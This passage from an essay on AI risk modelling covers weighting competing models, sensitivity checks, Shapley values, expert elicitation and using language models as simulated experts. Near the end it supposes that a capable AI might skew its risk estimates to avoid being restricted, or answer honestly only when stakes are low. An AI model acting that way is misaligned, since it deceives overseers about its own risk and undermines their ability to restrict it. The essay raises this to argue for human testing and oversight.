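None of this tests whether the six-step chain is the right structure. Bates tried a four-step version and got a broadly similar result, but merging steps adds no new routes to catastrophe. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, considers models in which several layers of protection must fail before disaster occurs. He argues that even someone with no reason to favour any answer should put the risk higher than it first appears, because of how the layers relate to each other. As with the stages of a cyberattack, treating related failures as independent can understate the chance that they all happen.

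A modeller who runs two or more structures can combine the results with weights:

$$\bar P=\sum_i w_i P_i$$

Here $P_i$ is the risk according to model $i$ and $w_i$ is the probability that this model is the best one. If a chain of steps gives 5% and a model based on conditions for survival gives 80%, equal weights produce a combined risk of 42.5%. Giving the chain a weight of 90% lowers this to 12.5%, so the weights can matter more than anything inside either model.

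Weather forecasters can use experience to decide how much weight to give each model. Suppose one model gave a 40% chance to the weather that occurred on each of ten days, and another gave it 80%. The evidence favours the second by about 1,000 to 1. As the example of ten safe years above showed, there is almost no evidence of this kind for AI risk models, so people have to set the weights by judgement. The Analytica model lets each user choose how much to trust Carlsmith's chain compared with more general arguments, such as the fate of other species once humans became more capable than they were. One forum commenter suggested, without much enthusiasm, surveying people about how good each model is.

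When models recommend different launch dates, a modeller should average each strategy's value across the models, not the dates themselves. In the invented case below, one model favours launching now and the other favours waiting 20 years. Waiting 10 years, the average of the two, is the worst of the three strategies.

| Strategy | Value in model A | Value in model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 90 | 20 | 55 |
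| Wait 10 years | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Wait 20 years | 20 | 80 | 50 |

Jackson and colleagues suggest that models may be useful even if their estimates are far apart, as long as they rank the possible interventions in the same order. For example, one model might estimate that three defences against cyberattacks would save $200 million, $100 million and $50 million a year, while another gives ten times those amounts. Both rank the first defence highest, but if it costs $500 million a year, it is worth buying only under the second model's estimate. A government could therefore use the shared ranking to decide which defence to try first, but not whether to pay for it. The agreement is also weaker evidence for the ranking if the inputs to both models came from the same experts.

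### Checks that need no catastrophe

The workshop participants proposed some measures of quality that don't depend on outcomes. One is sensitivity analysis, in which the modeller changes an input and measures how much the result changes. If a large change in an input hardly affects the result, an error in that input matters less. Jackson and colleagues warn that conclusions can also shift greatly across plausible inputs. In a decision model, the modeller should report whether the best strategy changes as the inputs vary.

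Another proposal is to check the stability of Shapley values, which divide a change in the result between the inputs that caused it. Suppose AI raises the number of cyberattacks from 100 to 150 a year and their chance of success from 2% to 6%. Successful attacks then rise from 2 to 9 a year. If we change the number of attacks first, it accounts for 1 of the 7 extra successes. If we change it second, it accounts for 3. The Shapley value for the number of attacks is the average of these, 2, which leaves 5 for the chance of success.

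The modeller repeats this sensitivity analysis with estimates from different experts. If the chance of success is always the more important input, the model is at least behaving consistently. This helps the modeller decide where to look for better data, but a consistently wrong model would also pass the test. For instance, if the model leaves out attacks that AI systems start on their own, changing the values of its existing inputs won't reveal the omission.

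Partial validation comes closer to testing a model against the world. Researchers can give some volunteers access to an AI system, give others none, and set both groups a hacking task. If the modeller has estimated that AI raises a beginner's chance of success from 10% to 30%, the trial can show whether that estimate is roughly right. The modeller has to make this comparison before putting the trial's results into the model, or the model will match the results because it was built with them. Even a good match covers only one stage of an attack, and can't show how many criminals would attempt it or whether they would choose an easier route.

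Past incidents provide a similar test, but the records are poor. Estimates of the damage from the same kind of attack vary widely between sources, and reports often omit whether the attackers used AI. Attacks made without AI, which are needed as a baseline, will also get harder to find as AI becomes part of ordinary hacking.

Participants wanted modellers to keep a list of every assumption, with the evidence for it and their confidence in it, because the world changes quickly. If a much more capable AI system or a new type of attack appeared, modellers could then use the list to find which parts of a model needed attention. Participants broadly agreed that models should be updated after such events, not only on a schedule, but they did not agree on how often. They also did not settle which tests a model must pass before anyone relies on it. The choice of tests probably depends on whether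 people want to use the model to choose defences or to declare an AI system safe.

### How far experts differ

With so little data, most inputs have to come from experts. Good practice is to use a trained facilitator, give the experts whatever evidence exists, and ask for a range as well as a best guess. In a Delphi process, the experts answer separately, see each other's reasoning, then revise their answers. Jackson and colleagues note that few people understand both AI and the danger in question well enough to give useful estimates. Skilled general forecasters may partly substitute for them, but nobody knows how well they can judge something as technical as one step of a cyberattack.

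Careful procedure doesn't make the experts agree. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* notes that one expert may give 15% and another 80% for the same question, a gap that would be unusual between two meteorologists. In Bates's survey, the 14 people who considered themselves experts gave an average probability of 76% that a misbehaving AI would go on to overpower humanity, compared with 57% for all respondents. This question accounted for most of the difference between the experts' overall estimates and those of all respondents. The experts may give higher estimates because they know more, but people who already find AI frightening are also more likely to become experts on it.

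Discussion may not resolve the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about the danger to humanity over the next century. In an earlier exercise, according to the Analytica article, forecasters and specialists agreed on many predictions about future AI but still disagreed about the risk after discussing it. Many of the forecasters seemed to distrust long, abstract arguments. A modeller can't represent that doubt by adjusting one of six steps, because the doubt applies to the whole chain.

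*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that governments should not base policy on such estimates. It argues that a state must be able to justify restrictions, such as limits on releasing AI models openly, to the people they burden. This is a strong objection to any policy that depends on one group's estimate, but a weaker one when the same strategy is best across the whole range of estimates, as in the deploy-or-wait example with 6% and 14%. A government that decides against restrictions also makes a judgement about the risk, even if it doesn't state a probability.

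### Asking language models about AI risk

Language models could substitute for scarce experts because they can answer thousands of questions cheaply. SaferAI's simulated experts, described earlier, gave probabilities close to those of the human experts. Jackson and colleagues add that giving a model the role of a particular kind of expert can improve its answers. But other research found that models favoured well-documented situations and that different models gave inconsistent answers.

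Agreement with human experts is also weak evidence of accuracy, because language models learn from what people have written. If the experts share a mistake, the model may have learned it from them. Nor does asking one model to play ten experts provide ten independent opinions. If each pair of answers has a correlation of $r$, then $n$ answers are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, ten simulated experts are worth about 1.2. A simulation that treats them as ten separate people will produce a range that is much too narrow.

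Using estimates from AI systems in a model of AI risk adds a problem of circularity, because the model is supposed to assess the same kind of system. An AI system capable enough to be dangerous might skew its answers if it recognised that they could affect whether developers restrict it. Ordinary errors could be circular too, because a system that underestimates what AI can do would also underestimate the risk from AI.

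Jackson and colleagues don't think this rules out using language models, but they want people to oversee the systems and test their answers. Modellers could start with questions whose answers became known only after a system's training, such as the results of new hacking trials. A system's good score on those questions would be little evidence that it can estimate extinction risk, and it wouldn't rule out that the system answers honestly only when the stakes are low. Until there are better tests, modellers should report language models' estimates separately from those of human experts and show whether the recommendation changes when the language models' estimates are left out.
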